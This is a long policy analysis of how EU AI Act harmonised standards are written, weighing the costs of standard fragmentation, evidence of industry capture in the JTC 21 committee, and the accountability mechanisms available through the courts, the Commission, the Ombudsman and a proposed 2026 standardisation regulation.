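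A more basic problem is that the figures measure the cost of complying with the AI Act, much of which would remain if the world had only one AI standard. The cost of fragmentation is the extra amount a company pays to meet a second standard. Suppose ISO/IEC 42001 alone would cost a company €80,000 and EN 18286 alone €100,000, but the company can meet both for €130,000 by reusing documents. If it needs the European standard anyway, fragmentation costs it €30,000. A lobbyist could instead add the two separate prices, each of them accurate, and report a burden of €180,000.

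The interviews contain some evidence about fragmentation, but no figures. Healthcare companies said that discrepancies between regulatory systems already delayed their entry into the EU and made the United States a more attractive first market. Other companies worried that EU countries would interpret the same requirements differently. A financial start-up compared this to its experience with the EU's payment-services rules, where differing national interpretations had made its operations less efficient. A single standard would not solve this problem if regulators in the 27 member states interpreted it differently.

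### The case for one international standard

In *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (2025), ICC asks governments to prioritise global, industry-driven standards over national or regional ones. A company could then learn one set of requirements and sell in many countries. This would help small companies most, because a large company can spread the cost of a compliance team over more sales. ICC also wants any regional standards to be identical to the international ones wherever possible. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, the German industry association Bitkom similarly asks the Commission to rely on existing industry practice wherever possible to avoid inconsistencies.

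A single standard would also have advantages for safety. Auditors would gain experience faster if they all worked from the same text, and buyers could compare results from different countries. Researchers who found a flaw in a test would have to persuade only one committee to fix it.

Peter Brown, who advises organisations on standards, criticises separate European work more sharply in an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. He argues that standards written only to implement a regulation isolate markets, when standards should help different markets work together. He also fears that China could use the EU's arguments to promote its own standards. He reports a complaint that the voting is unfair because European countries vote in both the international and the European committees, while countries outside the European system have no vote on European standards that affect their companies.

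Brown wrote after the October 2025 shortcuts, which had led the international committee to pause "parallel development", its arrangement for working in tandem with the European committee. The shortcuts kept the public enquiry and the national vote on each draft, so Brown overstates when he calls them an abandonment of consensus. The pause still caused a real problem, because European working groups did not know whether their drafts would continue as purely European texts.

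Supporters of separate European work reply that Europe needs standards that fit its law. Brown says that existing international standards might satisfy the Act's requirements, but the Commission examined the most obvious candidate and rejected it for stated reasons. A version of ISO/IEC 42001 that covered Article 17 would have to include the AI Act's compliance duties, and it is hard to see why two-thirds of the participating countries would vote for that. The standard works in so many countries partly because it lets each company choose its own objectives. That flexibility saves ICC's members money but puts the 900 loan applicants at some disadvantage.

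### The case for several

Differences in law and values are the most straightforward reason to have more than one standard. One country may prohibit lenders from using career breaks, while another allows it if the data predict defaults. A single standard would have to favour one country's choice or avoid the question. ICC would answer that standards can provide a common approach even where laws differ. That is often true of terms and procedures, which is a reason to share them, but it doesn't settle how many refusals are too many.

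Having several standards also lets people compare approaches, for example by checking whether AIUC-1's quarterly tests find more problems than the yearly audits for ISO/IEC 42001. But someone has to publish the results in a comparable form, and a list of certified companies doesn't show how many faults the auditors found or missed. Until then, companies pay more because there are several standards and learn little from the differences between them.

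The last argument is that a single standard creates a single point of failure. If its writers forget a group of people, auditors everywhere may overlook that group. Suppose two tests each miss one unfair tool in five. If a tool must pass both and the tests' flaws are unrelated, only one unfair tool in 25 will get through. If both tests copy the same flawed method, one in five will.

The protection that several standards offer therefore depends on how independent they are, and AI standards borrow heavily from one another. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definitions of machine-learning terms from ISO/IEC 22989 and many of its management terms from the ISO/IEC Directives. National bodies can also send the same experts to the European and international committees. Shared terms make the documents easier to use together, but a mistake in a shared definition will appear in every document that uses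 it.

The arguments on each side apply best to different parts of a standard. Common terms and measurement methods bring most of the savings that ICC wants and make experiments comparable. Laws and values differ most over how much harm is acceptable. International experts could agree on how to estimate the number of creditworthy people a lending tool refuses, and each legislature could then decide how many refusals to allow. The measurement method would still need independent checking, because every country would depend on it.

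## Industry capture and the evidence for it in AI committees

If many countries relied on the same method for measuring an AI system's errors, the people who wrote that method would have influence in all of them. Many such people work for companies that sell AI. Campaigners say these companies have captured the committees, and the companies reply that workable standards need their expertise. The most detailed evidence comes from JTC 21, the European committee. It shows fairly well that large companies have advantages there and use them, but is much less informative about whether they have changed what the standards require.

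### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Suppose a rule would cost each of ten companies €5 million and save each of ten million customers €10. The customers have twice as much at stake in total, but none of them will spend a year in committee meetings to save €10. Captured rules aren't always weak. Stigler's examples included occupational licences, which established members of a trade can use to keep newcomers out. A large AI company might likewise welcome paperwork that its smaller competitors can't afford.

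Daniel Carpenter and David Moss tightened the definition of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), limiting it to cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Gornet's *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025) quotes a looser definition, in which capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention. That definition would include a trade union that persuaded legislators to restrict the surveillance of workers.

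To prove capture in the stricter sense, an investigator needs a benchmark for the public interest, a shift away from it, and evidence that industry influence caused the shift. Suppose a draft standard on human oversight required the maker of a hiring tool to plant errors in its rankings and count how many the recruiters caught, but the final standard required only a training course. The AI Act's requirement of effective oversight would be the benchmark, and a comparison of the two texts would show the shift. The investigator would still have to show that the committee dropped the test because the toolmakers objected, and not for another reason, such as results that varied too much between offices.

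Some things people call capture fail this test. A committee full of company employees can write a strict standard if the companies want different things, or if the Commission refuses to accept a weak one. An engineer who wins an argument because she knows how the system works is using the expertise the committee wanted from her. A compromise can disappoint a consumer group even if no one steered it away from the public interest. Government pressure, such as the White House's instructions to NIST, doesn't count as capture either.

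### Who sits on JTC 21

The best-known count of JTC 21's members comes from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added some whom others had mentioned, and found 143. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, 13 (9%) from civil society, and the remaining 29 from other categories.

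The count supports the investigation's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards", less well than the 55% suggests. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American companies and four worked for Huawei, together about 12% of the 143.

Corporate Europe Observatory's list may overrepresent consultants, because it relies on members reporting their own membership, and civil servants have less to gain from a LinkedIn post. Gornet found that consultants use committee work to sell their expertise, and one of her interviewees complained of people who advertised their membership on social media without ever having taken an active part. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete but sees no reason to assume that some kinds of member report themselves more than others.

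Gornet, who joined the committee's work through the French standards body while researching her doctorate, had access to a better list. It named 218 people registered with the working group on foundational and societal aspects of AI, and she looked up each person's employer. She classed three in four as private sector, but that category covered everyone outside government and academia, including consumer groups and trade unions, so the figure doesn't measure industry's share. Multinational companies accounted for almost a third.

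The European Commission has given two different accounts of industry's share of the committee. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though they had no official figures. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025, but did not say how many people had answered.

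| Count | People counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 people linked to JTC 21 online | LinkedIn and other web searches | 55% from companies and consultancies |
| Gornet | 218 people registered with one working group | Official list, with employers looked up by hand | About 75% private, including consumer groups and unions |
| Committee survey | Members who answered a questionnaire | Members described themselves | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

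The campaigners' count and the committee's survey could both be accurate if some groups were more likely to answer the survey than others. Suppose that JTC 21 had 200 members, of whom 110 worked for companies or consultancies. If 30% of those 110 and 50% of the other 90 answered the questionnaire, there would be 33 replies from the companies and consultancies and 45 from everyone else. The 90 would then be a minority of the members but supply 58% of the answers.

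Classifying consultants differently could produce the same result even if response rates were equal. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 65 of the 143 people worked outside companies and consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the number outside industry would have risen to 72, just over half, assuming the survey had a suitable category for everyone else. A freelance consultant may be independent, or may have a client that the other committee members don't know about.

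It still seems more likely that most experts in early 2025 came from companies or consultancies, but the evidence is limited. The Commission's first answer adds little to the campaigners' count, because the membership list available to officials showed each expert's national standards body but not their employer.

The exact share also matters less than one might expect from the argument over it, because most members write nothing. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about fifteen people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. With so few people active, one diligent expert can have more influence than dozens of members who only read the emails.

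### How companies gain influence

Active participation in a committee takes a lot of time. One expert told Gornet that a single working group took 300 hours a year, or about a day a week. People who try to follow everything at both JTC 21 and SC 42 can spend 11 hours a week in meetings alone, some of them late at night in Europe because the international secretariat is American. A large company can make this someone's job, and one interviewee was in a team that worked only on standards. An academic usually does it on top of teaching and research, has to apply for grants to cover travel, and isn't named on the finished standard.

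Newcomers also have to learn procedures that can confuse even experienced members. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to documents had taken nine months. National authorities could help small businesses, civil society and academics take part, but the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that 8 of 14 member states had no office or contact person for this. Most of the small group of experts interviewed for Galvagna's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) had already described the time commitment, the opaque process and the dominance of industry voices.

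Europe organises standards work by country, which gives multinationals a further advantage. A multinational can join the national standards body wherever it has an office, while a small company normally joins only one. One of Gornet's interviewees said that when they presented a proposal, seven people from seven countries, all working for the same team leader, objected within ten seconds.

Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an anonymous expert with a very similar story, also involving seven countries and one line manager. Both accounts may come from the same person, so they should count as one. But two more of Gornet's interviewees reported similar behaviour. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company.

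This tactic works because sustained opposition prevents consensus. Seven objections from seven countries look like broad opposition, but they might be treated as one if the other experts knew they all came from the same company. At plenary meetings, experts have to display their name and country but not their employer. Most working groups now ask for the employer as well, according to one of Gornet's interviewees.

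Companies are also well represented in the national committees that decide how each country votes. According to the campaigners' figures, reported by Kroet in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, corporate interests made up 56% of the experts in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed, rather than speak for Microsoft. But she can choose how strongly to argue for it and when to raise difficult questions. Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024. Hosting is weaker evidence of influence, since national standards bodies take turns as hosts and a university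 provided the venue for the next meeting, in Bath.

Consultants are harder to assess because they can name their consulting firm rather than their clients, even where a group asks members to name their employers. Gornet's interviewees said that companies, particularly Chinese ones but also American ones, pay consultants to represent them. Outsiders can't easily check this because clients benefit from keeping the arrangement hidden.

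The people who write the first text and lead the discussion probably have the most influence. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones, according to a progress chart it published in autumn 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of these international standards, and six of the seven represented companies. A Huawei vice-president chaired SC 42, where employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led working groups. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that companies also offer their internal policies as material for new drafts. A company has less to change if the standard stays close to its existing policy.

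Experts can also use the rules to exhaust their opponents. One of Gornet's interviewees said that an expert who wants to stop a standard can argue over one paragraph for three hours, meeting after meeting, until the others give up and leave. This favours experts whose employers pay for their time.

### Funding and posts for other interests

EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in European standard-setting. The European Commission helps fund their work through yearly grants, which cover every subject from toys and machinery to AI.

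| Organisation | Interest represented | EU grants a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups and co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group and is active in several working groups |

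The total is about €4.2 million. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that is little evidence that they can match a company's effort. ETUC's grant probably pays for a few people to cover all the standards that affect European workers, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted four people from Microsoft alone on JTC 21.

The posts matter more than one would expect from the sums. SBS convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so that group produced EN 18286. A convenor has to seek agreement and can't dictate the text, but the multinationals did not hold this post.

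Small businesses aren't a substitute for consumers or workers, since many of them sell AI and want compliance to be cheap. But their interests differ from those of the largest companies. An expert from a small company told Gornet that small firms generally prefer specific instructions, while several interviewees accused the largest companies of preferring vague ones.

None of the four organisations can vote on a draft, so they have to persuade others. One civil-society expert described the strategy to Gornet as "contribute, contribute, contribute". Such groups also form alliances with academics and small companies, and one interviewee from outside industry had recruited about fifteen people to the committee. Groups outside industry therefore also organise to lobby, although industry can afford to do more of it.

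The Commission's own officials may be a stronger counterweight. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge drew on documents, observation and ten interviews, and found that officials had intervened in exceptional ways in the AI working groups, especially on fundamental rights. They also warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. An expert who spends 300 hours on a text may reasonably question whether the work was worthwhile if officials decide what it says. For now, though, even a company that controlled every working group would still need the Commission to accept its text.

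### Whether companies changed the text

The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the European standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for it.

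If the companies had won approval for their preferred standard, they would have gained a presumption of conformity from a text that lets each of them decide how much risk is acceptable. That would have been close to a textbook case of capture. But the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, so the companies did not get their preferred text in the dispute outsiders know most about.

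Companies may have benefited from delays in JTC 21's work. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year, and some of its interviewees suspected companies of causing delays deliberately. Legislators later postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were late, so companies that wanted more time got it. This is the most serious effect attributed to industry in JTC 21, but nobody has produced evidence that the companies planned it. The committee's shortage of experienced drafters would have caused delay on its own.

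The international definition of risk is weaker evidence of industry capture than it first appears, because ISO adopted this approach to risk in 2009, for organisations of every kind, eight years before SC 42 existed. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that multinationals shaped Europe's standards by writing the ISO/IEC texts, whose definition of risk would let a company balance its profits against people's rights. AI companies had good reason to keep that definition, but they didn't need to influence the committee to get it.

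Some of the empty definitions that Gornet's interviewees complained about probably come from ISO's habit of reusing text. For example, ISO defines "performance" as a "measurable result", which an auditor can't use to judge how well an AI system should perform. The same words appear in ISO's older standards on quality and environmental management.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines transparency for AI systems as making "appropriate information" about them available to the people concerned. Another interviewee was therefore wrong to say that the international definition covers a system's outputs but not the system itself, which would suit companies that want to keep their systems closed. A better criticism is that the definition gives companies a lot of room to decide what is appropriate.

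JTC 21's planned standard on bias comes closer to a shift away from the public interest, because its scope depends partly on which biases the provider and deployer call "unwanted". The AI Act is meant to protect job applicants from unfair rejection whether or not the maker of a hiring tool considers the bias unwanted, so this wording seems to fall short of the public-interest benchmark. But there is no public record of who proposed the wording, who objected or what the earlier wording was.

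Vague wording on bias can also have an innocent explanation. Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out in *Standardised bias?* that researchers disagree about what bias is and how to reduce it, and that the right answer depends heavily on where a system is used. A committee with no company employees would face the same difficulty and might also use general language.

Companies and some of their critics both want general language in the standards, though they want different things from the law. Gornet heard company experts argue that each company should set its own thresholds. Civil-society experts told her that standards should not decide how much interference with fundamental rights is acceptable, and should instead make companies document and disclose their choices. The strongest demands for precise technical requirements came mostly from academic computer scientists. If the committee publishes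 a vague standard, industry pressure may therefore not be the only cause.

At least one interviewee's account contradicts the idea of a captured committee. The interviewee recalled that industry initially opposed the trustworthiness framework, which grew into the drafts on logging, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission supported the project and it went ahead. Companies could still have weakened it afterwards, and several interviewees said that industry experts try to keep metrics out of standards by arguing that the field is immature. That argument is hard to assess from outside because it is sometimes true.

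The interviews by Gornet and Corporate Europe Observatory are good evidence of how experts behave in meetings, and especially of how outsiders experience that behaviour, but neither study traces a clause from a stronger draft to a weaker final version and shows that a company's influence caused the change. Gornet interviewed 16 people, ten of whom had joined through the French standards body, and she notes that many used the interview to promote their own position. She also withheld the names of the companies they accused, so those companies can't respond and nobody can check the accusations against the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory spoke to just over ten people, some of them anonymous.

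The successive drafts, the comments on them and the minutes could fill this gap, but CEN and CENELEC keep these documents within the committee. The European Commission says it would have to refuse access to such preparatory documents to protect the two bodies' commercial interests. Capture of a European AI standard therefore remains unproven, but this is little reassurance, because an outsider would find it very hard to prove even if it had happened.

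### Industry's reply

Companies don't deny that they are influential. An industry expert told Gornet that doing standardisation means doing lobbying. Defenders of this influence say that industry drives the work by contributing technical knowledge and people's time, and at least one interviewee from outside the largest companies agreed that those companies' perspective was necessary. The European Commission adds that it is reasonable for companies to help write harmonised standards because they are the main users.

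Industry engineers often know which requirements are workable, which is a good argument for including them on AI standards committees. Suppose a trade union proposes that the training data for a hiring tool must contain no errors. An engineer who has worked with such data points out that nobody can check a million old job applications, and suggests checking a random sample of 2,000 and setting a limit on the error rate. The new requirement is less strict, and an investigator who compared the drafts might take it for a concession to industry. But a company can meet it and an auditor can check it, so applicants are probably better protected.

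The argument is less convincing when "industry" means only the largest companies. A requirement that a company with a standards department can meet may ruin one with five employees, and one of Gornet's interviewees warned that mandatory management-system standards could kill small businesses. An employer that uses a hiring tool also needs different information than the company that sells it does. Even the largest companies disagree with one another, and Chinese companies have sometimes joined academics to block American proposals.

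Committees can draw on industry expertise without letting experts conceal whom they represent. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude the companies that provide AI systems, and their knowledge with them. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them. If every expert had to name their employer and any paying clients, the engineers could all stay, and the committee would know when several objections came from one company.

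## Who can check or overrule private standard-writers

CEN and CENELEC could adopt such a disclosure rule, but it is hard for outsiders to make them, because both are private associations with their own rules of procedure. Yet once the Commission cites one of their standards, AI systems that meet it are presumed to comply with the AI Act requirements it covers. Private experts working in confidence therefore help decide how much the Act protects job applicants.

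Legislators publish their bills, record their votes and can be voted out, but none of this applies to a standards committee. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has addressed this lack of accountability in two rulings, but both concern finished standards.

### Two rulings on finished standards

In October 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards, even though private bodies write them, because they form part of EU law. EU legislation gives the standards their legal effects, and the Commission requests them, monitors the work and publishes references to them. The case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that cracked after James Elliott Construction built it on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The builder blamed pyrite, a mineral that can make the stone swell. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court referred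 the question of interpretation to the Court of Justice.

The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide the builder's contract claim, so Irish judges could still apply Irish sales law to the stone. By the same reasoning, an employer might win a contract claim over a faulty hiring tool even if the provider had followed every cited standard. The ruling left open whether a court can strike down a standard's content as well as interpret it.

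In the second case, Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should be able to read the law that applies to them. The court left open whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard.

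According to the European Commission, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference. On that reading, anyone has had a strong claim to a free copy of EN 18286, the quality-management standard, since 14 October 2026. The draft standard on human oversight probably matters more to job applicants, but a lawyer acting for one has to get it through a national standards body and may have to pay. People therefore gain the right to read a standard only after it is too late for them to influence the text.

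Neither ruling settled who may see drafts, experts' comments, minutes or membership lists. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter, made this point about agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that such documents are not EU law, so the 2024 ruling creates no overriding public interest in releasing them. That is a fair reading of the ruling, but other grounds could justify disclosure, such as the standards' effect on fundamental rights.

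### The Commission's powers

After the 2016 ruling, the Commission tightened its procedures. It revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and moved references to the standards to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It now describes its role as "central" before, during and after drafting, although its powers differ a good deal between stages.

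| Stage | Who can act | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | Commission | Choose the subjects and set conditions | Standards bodies may decline the request |
| During drafting | Commission | Attend meetings, review drafts, require a report every six months | No vote, and no control of technical content |
| Before citation | Commission | Refuse to cite the standard | Cannot rewrite it |
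| After citation | A member state or the European Parliament | File a formal objection | The Commission decides the outcome |
| When standards are missing or inadequate | Commission | Adopt common specifications | Only under conditions set by law |

In early 2026 seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. The Commission says it may not interfere with a draft's technical content as long as the draft complies with EU law and the request. But legal and technical questions overlap. If a draft let a provider pass by showing that recruiters catch one planted error in ten, that threshold would look technical, but it would also raise a legal question, because the law requires oversight to be "effective". The Commission could therefore object to a good deal of technical content while staying within its role.

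In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials, including some from its Joint Research Centre, reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission often relies on outside consultants for such checks, but it used its own staff for AI. The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with how the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope. The Commission has described these problems only in general terms and didn't say whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed. Too vague seems more likely, because the Commission insists on requirements that an auditor can verify.

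The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for its consultants, and they will use it again for the final reviews. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. A human-oversight standard that required only training certificates would do badly on the last criterion. EN 18286 also does badly on it, because quality management is about the company, but the Commission cited that standard anyway, so the checklist evidently leaves some room for judgement.

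Another criterion is that drafters should avoid interpreting the law. This is sensible, since interpretation is a job for courts, but it gives a committee one more reason to avoid phrases such as "strictly necessary" in the rule on sensitive data.

If a weak standard gets through, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection arguing that the cited standard does not entirely satisfy the law. The Commission, which approved the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to it. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool that complies with the standard can't start this procedure herself and would have to persuade her government or the Parliament to act.

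### Common specifications under Article 41

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write the technical requirements itself if the standards bodies decline its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request, or deliver standards that don't adequately address fundamental rights. It may also do so only if no cited standard already covers the requirements and none is expected within a reasonable time. The Commission has to consult the Act's advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the text.

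A company that follows a common specification gains the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard, but a company that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the common specification where the two overlap, which limits the risk of two official texts covering the same ground for long.

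CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines by September 2025, so one of the conditions for common specifications was clearly met. The Commission nevertheless told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any. It preferred to support JTC 21, perhaps with guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write, but following it gives a company no presumption of conformity.

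The standards bodies want common specifications to remain rare. CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked the Commission to use them only in exceptional cases and under clearly defined conditions, to avoid undermining a "market-driven" system. They also asked for the same model article in each product law, based on the one in the EU's machinery regulation, and noted that the AI Act already has a similar provision. CEN and CENELEC have an interest in this, because their national members sell standards and the Commission publishes common specifications free. But *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), a government agency, similarly recommends harmonised standards as the main instrument.

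The Swedish agency also asks for clearer safeguards on transparency and inclusiveness in the drafting of common specifications. Companies lobby the Commission too, and a small unit without its own experts could come to rely on material from the largest companies. The main difference from private standard-writers is that the Commission is a public institution, so citizens can request its documents under EU law and complain to the Ombudsman if it refuses.

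### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory tried the Ombudsman route. In May 2025 it sent the Commission a legal paper arguing that standard-setting had to respect the rule of law, and requested the employers of JTC 21's experts along with the agendas and minutes of one working group. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, on 16 July. Its complaint made four demands:

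- The Commission should publish the experts' affiliations.
- Consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- Minutes and working documents should be public.
- The Commission should do more to balance the interests on the committees.

In August the Commission replied to the request for documents that the department responsible did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held nothing showing who employed the experts. But it later told the Ombudsman that five officials in its AI unit could log in to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' online platform. Officials can therefore read at least some of the committee's papers there without the Commission "holding" them for the purposes of a public request.

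The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices about safety and rights as well as technical ones. Anjinho also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. That statement seemed hard to reconcile with the James Elliott ruling, in which the Court referred to "detailed monitoring".

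In a more careful reply on 12 February 2026, the Commission said that the complainant had quoted the statement incompletely. It accepted its duty to monitor the work and assess the final text, but left responsibility for technical content with the standards bodies. It also listed CEN and CENELEC's efforts to inform the public, including a website and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. But in the newsletter's February 2026 issue, ETUC told readers that all ongoing projects were confidential and referred them to their national standards body for details.

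The code of conduct for experts also restricts what outsiders can learn. In January 2025 the European Commission defended the process by pointing out that the code includes transparency and that participants are reminded of the code at every meeting. But under the same code, experts are not supposed to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. An expert who discovered that seven objections from seven countries had come from one company would probably break the code by naming the company to a journalist.

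In April 2026 Anjinho thanked the Commission for its detailed answers and for documents, some of which came from the standards bodies. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from those bodies, and asked for a meeting by mid-June.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that procedures for designing such important measures should be transparent, encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open,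 and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office put this call for transparency in the headline of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision clears the Commission of administrative failings, but it doesn't show that JTC 21 is free from capture. Anjinho's mandate covers EU institutions, not private associations, so she could not rule on how CEN and CENELEC behaved. Her suggestions are not binding. The campaigners got official support for greater openness, but no right to see the membership list.

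### The October 2026 proposal

Legislators can change the rules that the Ombudsman could only comment on. The Commission had already proposed a new regulation on 6 October 2026, seven weeks before the decision, to replace the 2012 law that governs European standard-setting. It must still pass the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The main changes, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), are:

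- clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests, with common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure"
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under conditions and safeguards
- interim documents that companies could use to support a claim of conformity before the full standard is ready
- a role for other standards organisations where the need is urgent or highly specialised
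- stronger duties to include small businesses, civil society, academics and public authorities, along with new transparency and accountability requirements
- free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories

In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) adds a Chief Standardisation Officer and a European centre of excellence to the list. She writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal.

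EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) reports that a Commission official, at a hearing in March, presented the reform as a core element of the EU's plan for competitiveness. Capture was not the main reason for it. The Commission expects the reform to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The AI work has missed its deadlines but does not look slow by the system's usual pace. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the first request to citation, and the human-oversight standard will have taken just over four if it reaches the Official Journal in mid-2027.

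### New checks and new openings for industry

The transparency requirements could make capture easier to detect, depending on what they make standards bodies publish. Totals for each type of member would not help much, because the committee's own survey already produced such totals, which conflict with the campaigners' count. A public list of members' employers and paying clients would let anyone check both counts. Researchers would still need the drafts and comments to trace a company's influence on the text.

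Free access to finished standards would help in a more limited way. A charity could read every cited AI standard without paying and look for weak requirements, but it still wouldn't know who had proposed them. Someone would also have to replace the lost sales revenue. Three small-business groups, including SBS, warn in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) against taking this money from the support for small companies' experts.

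The same groups noticed that the proposal seems to limit the role of organisations that represent small businesses and other interests to standards that support EU legislation. If their funding were limited in the same way, they might have to stop working on international standards. That would be a serious loss in AI, where many European drafts resemble ISO and IEC texts. If a consumer expert joins only when JTC 21 adopts an international draft, the companies' editors have already settled most of the wording. In December SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small businesses.

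The use of outside specifications is the clearest new opening for capture. If the Commission cited the Frontier Model Forum's framework on jailbreaks, for example, the Forum's members would gain legal recognition for their own text without having to persuade any consumer group or national standards body. The safeguards might prevent this, perhaps by limiting citation to texts from organisations that have open membership and must answer objections. IEEE's standard on levels of transparency would probably meet those conditions, but the Forum's current process would not.

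Interim documents carry a related risk. CEN can already publish a Technical Specification without a public enquiry, and the small-business groups favor citing such documents because companies would gain legal certainty sooner. But companies that have built products around an interim text will resist a stricter final version, and they can truthfully say that changing would be expensive. An expiry date would help because companies would know from the start that the text was temporary.

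The effect of the fallback, in which the Commission takes over the drafting if the committee misses its deadline, is harder to predict. A company that expects the Commission's version to be stricter has a reason to compromise in the committee before the deadline, while one that expects a more lenient version has a reason to delay. The small-business groups want common specifications and other standards organisations used only as a last resort, mainly because they fear fragmentation.

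The reform would probably reduce hidden influence in CEN and CENELEC if legislators require participants to disclose their employers and clients. But it could increase capture overall if outside organisations can produce texts with the same legal effect under weaker rules. The simplest protection would be to apply the same participation and disclosure rules to every organisation whose text the Commission recognises.

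### A public track or faster partners

Some academics favour larger changes, such as a second track, led by the Commission, for standards that affect fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC would keep the more technical work. Supporters argue that putting the AI Act into practice means answering hard questions about values, which private standards bodies are unlikely to do. JTC 21's decision to leave out the rule on sensitive data is good evidence for this.

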